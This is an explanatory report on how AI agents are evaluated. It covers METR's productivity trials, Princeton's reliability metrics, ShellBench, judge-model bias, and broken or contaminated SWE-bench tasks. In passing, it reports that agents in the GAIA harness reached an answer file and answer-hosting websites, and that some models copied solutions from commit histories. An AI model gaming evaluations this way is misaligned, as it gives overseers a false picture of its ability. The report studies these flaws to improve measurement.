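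METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

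Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour unaided. AI halves the time on 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total by 15%. If the developer withholds 15 of those 30 from a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only about 9% on the remaining 85. Randomisation makes the two groups in the trial comparable with each other, but the submitted tasks still include too few that AI speeds up to be representative of the developer's work.

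METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the speed-up. This conclusion depends on developers correctly judging which tasks would gain most. The first trial gives some reason to trust that judgment, because developers were better at ranking tasks than at predicting the overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how large the bias might be. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers with high gains raises the estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%, but the analysis deliberately leans towards high values, and 20% is not meant as a best guess.

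The first trial already had some task selection. The participant who wrote about his experience said that he, too, had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large, open-ended ones. This probably made AI look somewhat worse in the 2025 results, though nobody knows by how much. It doesn't explain the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times, because the exit survey asked them about the tasks in the trial.

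In the second experiment, selection also continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious problem than withholding tasks, because the two groups may no longer be comparable. In the first trial, the accidental losses were nearly equal, with seven unfinished tasks in the group without AI and six in the other.

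Agents made task times harder to record. If a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends ten minutes checking the result, the task can be recorded as taking 15 minutes, which is closer to the labour involved, or 55, which is how long somebody waited for the result. The gap between the two figures grows as agents work for longer without supervision.

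METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but would cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but would be less realistic than letting them choose their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but would give those who rely on AI most even more reason not to take part.

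## Princeton's twelve reliability metrics

METR's trial measured time, not whether an AI would get the same request right again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed twelve metrics to measure an agent's reliability separately from how often it succeeds. They released a preprint in February 2026, then a corrected version with newer models for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They mainly conclude that over two years of model releases, accuracy (the share of tasks an agent gets right) improved a lot, but reliability improved only slightly.

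Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure when an agent gets the right result unsafely. Nobody can list all the situations an agent will face, and its operating conditions keep shifting as the software around it changes.

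The group instead looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control, and settled on four: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Flight-critical software has to be consistent, behaving the same way every time. Aviation sensors have to be robust enough to work in extreme temperatures and turbulence. For predictability, nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. For safety, aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

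| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and similar quantities stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
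| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompts | How much accuracy survives rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
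| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency, and a corrected formula

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task K times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If three out of five runs succeed, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because people can plan around a task that an agent always fails. Under pass^k, consistent failure scores 0.

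The preprint used a different formula, 1 − s²/(p(1 − p)), where s² is the sample variance of the outcomes. Sample variance divides the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 instead of K. With three successes in five runs, s² is 0.30 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so the result is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Four successes also give −0.25, because s² is always K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p). Any mix of successes and failures over K runs therefore gets the same value. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the researchers then set negative values to zero.

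| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | After raising negatives to zero | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint's metric was therefore only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That is useful to know, but it gave an agent that succeeds four times out of five the same score as one that succeeds about half the time. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page where the researchers explain the fix and publish updated results.

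An agent with an even chance of success on every task should get a corrected score of zero, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because some tasks will come out 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 90% of all runs can't score below 0.64, however its failures are spread across tasks, while one that succeeds half the time could score close to zero. So when an already accurate agent becomes more accurate, its minimum outcome consistency also rises.

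Two further metrics compare the mix and the order of the actions an agent takes in its successful runs. If one run goes search, read, calculate, write and another goes read, search, calculate, write, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order score is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. This example needs two substitutions in four actions, so its order score is 0.5.

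An agent should not necessarily take the same route every time. An auditor would prefer that it did, but an agent that has hit an obstacle needs to try something else. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving out the two action metrics where flexibility is useful.

The resource metric is e^(−CV), where CV is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, averaged over several quantities such as cost. If the standard deviation is on average a quarter of the mean, the score is 0.78.

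### Robustness

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

R = min(accuracy under the changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that normally completes 60% of tasks and completes 54% when its tools sometimes fail has a fault robustness of 0.9. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent that does better under faults still scores 1.

Because fault robustness is a relative measure, a weak agent can score very well. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of its tasks but has a fault robustness of 1.00. Tool failures barely lower its accuracy, since it already fails most tasks without them.

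### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

After each run, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. To calculate calibration, they sort the runs into ten bins by stated confidence and take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is the share of all success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

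The Brier score is 1 − mean((c − y)²), where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians normally use the name for the squared error itself, where lower is better.)

The difference between calibration and discrimination matters a lot when deciding which work to check. For example, two agents might each write ten refund memos and get seven right. Agent A gives 70% confidence for every memo, while Agent B gives 95% for each correct memo and 30% for each wrong one.

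| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its manager has to read all ten memos to find the three bad ones. Agent B's percentages are somewhat off, but the manager could catch every mistake by reading only the three memos with low confidence. Agent B gets a better Brier score, and the researchers use that score alone to measure predictability.

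Agents are asked for their confidence only at the end of a run. Their ratings may help a manager decide whether to check a memo, but they come too late to help decide whether to give the agent the task, or to stop a run that has already gone wrong. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, also objected that a model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question.

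### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Another language model reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules and grades the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). In customer-service tasks, the rules cover unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks and customers who try to persuade the agent to bypass a policy.

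Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because the violations that matter most are rare. Averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The researchers want any deterioration in safety to count as a reason not to deploy an agent, whatever its other scores.

This reasoning seems right, but it is also an objection to the safety score, which is itself an average. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, such as skipping an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder. The harm metric does distinguish them, at 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second. But severity is capped at 1, the value for "high", so a wrongly charged customer and a deleted database could receive the same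 grade.

The grading also depends on how well the judging model assesses harm, and the PREreview reviewer pointed out that nobody had established this. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to compare the judge's assessments with human ones.

### The experiment

The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the final version covers 15, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks, using one harness per benchmark. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

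Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered the names and formats that tools used. For models that allow it, they also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Results still vary somewhat at that setting, for example because of rounding in parallel calculations.

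Models that reason at length before answering don't let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues left those at their defaults. Many newer models are of this kind, and the default settings may have made them look less consistent than older models that ran at a temperature of zero. However, the researchers found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, so any such effect was too small to reverse the comparison.

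The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were too ambiguous to have one right answer. Removing them raised accuracy considerably and improved predictability scores, particularly calibration. An agent that correctly completes a task and says so with confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that fails a broken task every time counts as perfectly consistent.

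The researchers also found problems with GAIA when they audited their harness. Agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites hosting the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. That fault would have lowered accuracy but raised outcome consistency, because agents would fail those tasks in all five runs.

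### Paraphrases and broken tools

Rewording the instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than technical failures did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On Princeton's tracker, the 15 agents keep an average of 97% of their normal accuracy when tools fail and 86% when the instructions are paraphrased. Eight of the 15 have a fault robustness of 1.00, while none scores above 0.96 on paraphrases.

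This may be partly because the faults were easy to overcome. If each call to a tool has an independent 20% chance of failing, an agent that tries up to three times will get through 99.2% of the time. Timeouts and error messages are also easier to notice than an outdated note on what a table's columns mean, or a tool that returns plausible but incorrect data. High fault robustness here is decent evidence that agents retry, but weak evidence of how well they recover from faults in long tasks, where an error can spread before anyone notices it.

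The paraphrase result depends on GPT-4o having preserved the meaning of each task. If GPT-4o dropped a date or a condition, the agent would lose accuracy because it lacked information it needed.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern, in which agents that cope well with reworded prompts are systematically brittle when the structure of the task changes. It tested agents on software repair, data transformation and the use of programming functions. Its changes were more demanding than Princeton's. In one, the agent had to retrieve the bug description from a separate issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Others renamed variables throughout a project or added decoy functions to the documentation.

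The accuracy an agent loses depends on how severe the change is, and neither study puts changes in wording and changes in the environment on a common scale. Princeton's results therefore don't show that wording matters more than the environment.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The evidence for the main claim differs between benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues report moderate reliability gains on τ-bench over 24 months but almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the tracker, are clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published these results.

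The table gives the tracker's combined scores for four of the 15 agents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Median accuracy | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

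Reliability improves less than accuracy from the worst agent to the best, but the raw gains exaggerate the difference because the two scales aren't directly comparable. Accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by only 0.16. However, the worst agent, which fails five out of six tasks, already scores 0.69 for reliability because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose, which leaves less room for improvement. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 76% smaller than the worst agent's for accuracy and 52% smaller for reliability.

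Reliability also rises with accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 agents. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of their metrics as independent of accuracy. The PREreview reviewer suggested checking whether the metrics overlap. Predictability and accuracy largely do, with a correlation of about 0.9, but the correlation between consistency and accuracy is only about 0.5.

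The results give some support to an opposing view, that reliability will mostly improve without separate work as models improve. Calibration and compliance have improved noticeably in recent models. The least accurate agent on the tracker breaks a rule in about a third of its tasks, and the most accurate in about 1%. The researchers report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size.

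An agent's calibration and Brier scores can improve just because it succeeds more often, even if it gets no better at judging its own work. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task, so its confidence never distinguishes its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 17% of tasks, its calibration score is 0.27 and its Brier score is 0.33. If it succeeds on 80%, the scores rise to 0.90 and 0.83.

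The most accurate agent on the tracker roughly fits this pattern. Its calibration is 0.80 and its Brier score 0.81, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance. Each of the three most accurate agents would have had a higher Brier score if it had stated its own average success rate every time. The agent with the highest overall reliability has a discrimination of 0.75. According to Rabanser and colleagues, discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

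Consistency is the other dimension that hasn't clearly improved as models have become more capable. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. This explanation is plausible but untested. Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they chose than in the order they took them.

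### The average, and how far it can be trusted

The equal weights are a choice, and the PREreview reviewer also objected to them. A bank would care more about violations than about steady running costs, and a researcher might care about neither. Rabanser and colleagues invite users to set their own weights but give no procedure for it. The choice affects the top of the table, where the most accurate agent loses first place mainly because it is less consistent.

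Individual metrics are more informative than the overall score. Two agents on the tracker have almost the same accuracy (50.3% and 49.9%) and similar overall reliability (0.80 and 0.77). But the first has lower outcome consistency (0.55, compared with 0.67) and keeps more of its accuracy when requests are paraphrased (96%, compared with 87%). A company that runs the same request every month might reasonably choose the second agent, while one whose customers ask for refunds in many different ways might choose the first.

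In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how their conclusion could be wrong. One possibility is that unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough. They think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also note that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That guess is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it because no agent in it is anywhere near 99%.

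### Short tasks

The classical definition of reliability specifies a period of time, but none of the twelve metrics does, so an agent could score well on all of them and still break down after six hours. Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over long sessions as future work and note that existing benchmarks use episodes lasting minutes.

GAIA's three difficulty levels are the closest the experiment comes to varying task length. On harder tasks, most agents' use of resources became less predictable, and calibration and discrimination got slightly worse. Robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty. Outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some agents and fell for others. It can rise because an agent that can't do the hardest tasks at all will fail them consistently.

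Longer tasks would also require changes to the metrics. The action-order score gives differences at the start of a run the same weight as those at the end, even though some early variation is natural while an agent gathers information. Raj and colleagues propose a version that gives later differences more weight, arguing that an agent still changing course near the end is probably in trouble. Evaluators would need to measure an agent's confidence several times during a run, so that a person could step in before an error became permanent. Running each task five times is affordable when a run takes minutes but expensive when it takes a day.

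## ShellBench and the trustworthiness of benchmark scores

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle everyday requests when the files they need sit among outdated, contradictory and sometimes fraudulent ones. Its November 2026 tests covered twelve models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks. One model did not run in one harness, leaving 59 model-harness combinations and 53,100 runs. The most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its runs, though that figure depends heavily on what counted as a pass.

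### One task and its score

The tasks are based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. Software grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, read samples from the 250 largest groups. It wrote a short scenario for each of the 233 groups that were coherent. Human developers then created a workspace and a request to fit each scenario, and four other people reviewed the result. The tasks therefore cover subjects that real users asked about, but with invented files, people and traps.

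In one task, the agent gets 180 files and has to pick one restaurant for a user called Zainab, who wants a place for four people after work. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email from that afternoon says it is closed for a private event. A Thai restaurant has a table, but at the wrong branch. One guest is allergic to shellfish and another to sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. Kesar Kitchen is the only restaurant that meets all the requirements.

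Ninety of the tasks, including this one, each have a list of 5 to 13 yes/no criteria for correctness or safety. GPT-6.1 Sol checks a run against the list, and the run passes only if it meets every criterion. The other ten tasks have tests written as code.

Of 531 runs at the dinner task, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. In 331 runs, the only failure was that the note did not name all the required files. Zainab had asked for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", and the criterion requires five records: the group chat, her calendar, past receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. That seems strict, since an agent could reasonably settle the budget and timing with fewer. Naming sources matters to somebody who wants to check the choice, but this rule treats a missing file name as being as serious as choosing a closed restaurant.

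Koc and colleagues also rescored the benchmark without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, so about a third of its failures came only from those criteria. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. Spotting outdated information is much of what makes the tasks messy, so the higher figures are not more accurate.

### The same tasks keep failing

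Averaged over the five harnesses and three effort levels, Astra succeeded at least once in three runs on 75.1% of tasks, and all three times on 48.8%. If every task had had the same 62.5% chance of success in each run, Astra would have succeeded at least once on 94.7% of tasks (1 − 0.375³) and all three times on 24.4% (0.625³).

The reported rates determine the full distribution of successes per task over three runs. Let a be the share of tasks with exactly one success and b the share with exactly two. Then a + b = 0.751 − 0.488 = 0.263. The average number of successes is 3 × 0.625 = 1.875, which equals a + 2b + 3 × 0.488. Solving the two equations gives a = 11.5% and b = 14.8%.

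| Successes in three runs | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had the same 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra's three runs of a task therefore all had the same result about three-quarters of the time, compared with 30% if its failures had fallen evenly across tasks. This is encouraging for anyone deciding what to delegate, because one carefully checked run is a good guide to the next. Two runs of the same task both succeed 53.7% of the time (the 48.8% of tasks that passed all three runs, plus a third of the 14.8% that passed exactly two). Since 62.5% of all runs succeed, a run that follows a success on the same task succeeds 86% of the time (53.7/62.5). A run that follows a failure succeeds only 23% of the time.

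A company could try each recurring task once, check the result, and delegate the tasks that pass. About one in seven repeats of those tasks would still fail, which is a high rate for refunds. Retrying failed tasks looks less promising because somebody still has to pick out the good result, which for the dinner task would mean opening the emails. The retries themselves can be cheap, since three attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $0.57 and one by Astra costs $1.10.

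These percentages also come from repeating each task with exactly the same files, harness and effort level. Next month's refund memo will have new data, and a task that always fails in one harness may pass in another. Three runs are too few to show that a task is hopeless, since an agent with a 30% chance of success will fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Koc and colleagues break their results down by model and harness rather than by kind of request, so a user with a new task can't look up which group it belongs to.

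Clustering also makes the average less certain. Astra's 4,500 runs covered only 100 tasks, and more runs on those tasks would add little information about how it performs on new ones. On a fresh set of similar tasks, its pass rate could plausibly be up to 7 percentage points higher or lower.

Models with similar average pass rates can also differ in how often they repeat a success. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 47.4% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0%, but Opus passed all three attempts on 29.4% of tasks, compared with 26.0% for Muse.

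### Correct answers that broke a safety rule

The agent met every correctness criterion in 26,151 runs, but it failed a safety criterion in 2,589 of them (9.9%). In one task, the agent writes to a clinic about an appointment. A private calendar entry helps it choose a time, but mentioning the entry in the reply breaks a rule. A user who checked only whether the time was suitable would miss the violation.

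Astra had a safety failure in 6.5% of its otherwise correct runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the worst model on this measure, had one in 20.7%. Of all 53,100 runs, correct or not, 15.7% had a safety failure.

ShellBench's safety criteria cover very different failures. In a task about freight charges, 40.3% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, 79.5% failed a criterion about making sure that someone collects a child from school. An agent fails that criterion if it recommends a bad plan or says nothing about the child. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks that Koc and colleagues chose for public release penalize omissions in this way, so they partly measure completeness. Leaving a child at school can reasonably be called a safety failure, but ShellBench has no measure of severity to distinguish it from leaking a transaction number.

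### Changing the harness

The choice of harness made little difference on average. Average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across models. Koc and colleagues attributed 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model, 0.4% to the harness, and the other 4% to particular pairings of model and harness and to chance. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the harness is often what limits an agent, but only for short everyday tasks.

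The 95.7% also depends on which models were tested, because adding very weak ones makes the choice of model look more important. Among the five best models, the choice of model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a harness called Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, so an evaluator who used only one harness could have ranked either model higher, depending on which one they used.

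Muse Wonder Full had the largest gap, passing 56.0% of its runs in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. In Claude Code, 18.9% of its runs failed every criterion, and Koc and colleagues count such runs as having left no files. Without them, its pass rate would have been 47%, close to its average. The model and the harness may have been poorly matched, but the experiment can't show what went wrong, because switching harness changes the instructions, the tools and the surrounding software at once.

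Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw came first with 45.23% to Pi's 45.22%, but it dropped to fourth in the rescoring without the source and outdated-information criteria.

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that the researchers did not test the models in the AI companies' own consumer products. It also reports that even Astra succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. That is true of its average across the five harnesses, but in three of them the share was above half, reaching 54.7% in Codex.

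The effort setting changed some models' scores substantially. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest setting to 48.9% at its highest, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

### A contestant as the judge

GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and also competed, finishing third with 61.4%. As judge, it opened the files an agent had created or changed and graded one criterion at a time, without seeing a reference answer. A model judge can accept a correct answer in any wording, which a simple text comparison can't, but it also makes mistakes.

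To check the judge, people graded a sample of 290 decisions without seeing its verdicts. They produced usable labels for 278, and the judge agreed with 250 of those (89.9%). The researchers had stratified the sample by verdict, so this isn't the agreement rate to expect on ordinary runs, and the separate rates for passes and fails are more useful. People confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%).

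The 94% confirmation rate applies to individual criteria, but a run must pass every criterion in its task, typically seven or eight. If the judge's mistakes were independent, people would confirm every verdict on a run that passed eight criteria only about 61% of the time (0.94⁸). Mistakes probably concentrate on a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the true figure higher. The graders never assessed whole submissions, so nobody knows how much higher. The researchers also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

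The safety verdicts are less reliable. In the sample, people confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 safety fails and rejected 3 of its 84 safety passes. Across the benchmark, 94% of safety verdicts are passes, so at the sample's error rates, about 2.5% of all safety verdicts would be false alarms and 3.4% would be missed violations. The sample is small, but these errors would roughly cancel out, so the overall rate of safety failures may be about right even though the judge often fails the wrong run.

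Koc and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the judge for each model, so nobody can tell whether Sol favoured its own work. Only 1.1 points separate the top three models, so a small bias could change their order. Sol also wrote the scenarios, and an automated check used trial runs by Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether draft tasks were fair and suitably difficult. The check could have helped or hurt those two models, depending on which tasks it rejected. Having people grade the same number of submissions from each leading model would test directly for favouritism. Another option, which Koc and colleagues mention, is to combine judges from different model families.

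None of this threatens the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Luna, which is 44 points.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench

Tests written as code avoid having a model grade itself, but they can also be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent doing nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. In 2026 OpenAI audited two versions of SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark.

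The first was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, with three experts reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features beyond those in the description.

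The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them, so it can't be extended to the other 362. If the engineers were right, the rate for the full set is at least 16.4%, since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems. Choosing problems this way was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lax, because a model would usually pass those.

If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6% without inside knowledge, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated parameter called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

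That suggested contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns. For at least some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that parts of the benchmark were in the models' training data. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems the models could reproduce, so their scores can't be corrected for contamination.

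OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale, the data company that built SWE-bench Pro, describes two safeguards against contamination in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). It took public code only from projects whose licences make AI companies wary of training on it, and it added private code from businesses. Of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, and the best score on those rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

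In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which were then reviewed twice. Researchers assisted by agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by a team of engineers judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which was a share of only part of that benchmark. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. They also don't cover Scale's 1,134 private tasks.

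One person's audit, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimates but compatible with them, because OpenAI also counts some tasks as broken when their tests are too lax and accept incomplete fixes. Lax tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the public tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Leaving those tasks out reduces OpenAI's two estimates to about 23% and 25%.

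Flawed tests can therefore push a score in either direction. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks aren't known to be broken, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have passed some of these because the tests were lax, and others through lucky guesses or memory. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

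Small leads on such a benchmark mean very little. Sakana AI's table in June showed Fugu Ultra leading by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, a difference of about 33 public tasks.

Broken tasks also make failures look more clustered than they are, because an agent will fail an impossible task on every run. Some of the 24.9% of tasks that Astra never completed successfully may have an unreasonable criterion rather than a difficult request. Four people reviewed each ShellBench task, which is reassuring, but experts had also reviewed SWE-bench Verified.

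### Turning real sessions into tests

ShellBench takes only the subjects of its tasks from real users. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve more of the original work. Its 281 tasks were drawn from 110,170 recorded sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is also built from workplace sessions.

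Lv and colleagues changed each session in three ways:

- They rebuilt the workspace as it stood before the agent started, including the files and software it needed, and replaced private material with harmless substitutes.
- They rewrote the request so that it made sense alone. An employee might have typed "do the same for April", which means nothing without the earlier conversation.
- They wrote a program that checks the final files and output, for example whether a table exists and has the right contents.

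They then ran trial agents on the drafts to find bugs, and repaired or discarded the faulty drafts. Every agent now starts from an identical copy of the workspace and faces the same check, so evaluators can repeat a task as often as they like.

Each change removes some of the mess. Once the request is rewritten, the agent no longer has to work out or ask what "the same" refers to. A program can check whether a file has the right columns but not whether the code is well designed or secure, and the researchers dropped tasks that called for subjective judgment. They were also more likely to remove or simplify tasks that depended on passwords, private services, on-screen applications or unstable outside websites. A session in which an employee corrected the agent several times becomes a single instruction, and the agent gets no help from anyone while carrying it out.

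Lv and colleagues argue that the tasks still resemble the original work. They compared the 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions in which agents used tools, looking at the type of task, the number of user messages, the tools available and the number of tool calls. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, the largest difference was 0.045. This is a close match on features that are easy to count, but it doesn't show that the filtering left ambiguity or difficulty unchanged, and quality screening alone removed 83% of the sessions that had survived basic cleaning. The researchers also acknowledge that the sessions reflect OpenClaw's developer-oriented users, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

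The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of tasks in a single run and 75.1% at least once in three runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 96%, so failures cluster on certain tasks here too. A program, not a model, judged these runs, which makes it less likely that ShellBench's clustering is just a quirk of its judge. Lv and colleagues don't report how often all three runs succeeded, but their two figures imply that this happened on between 47% and 61% of tasks.

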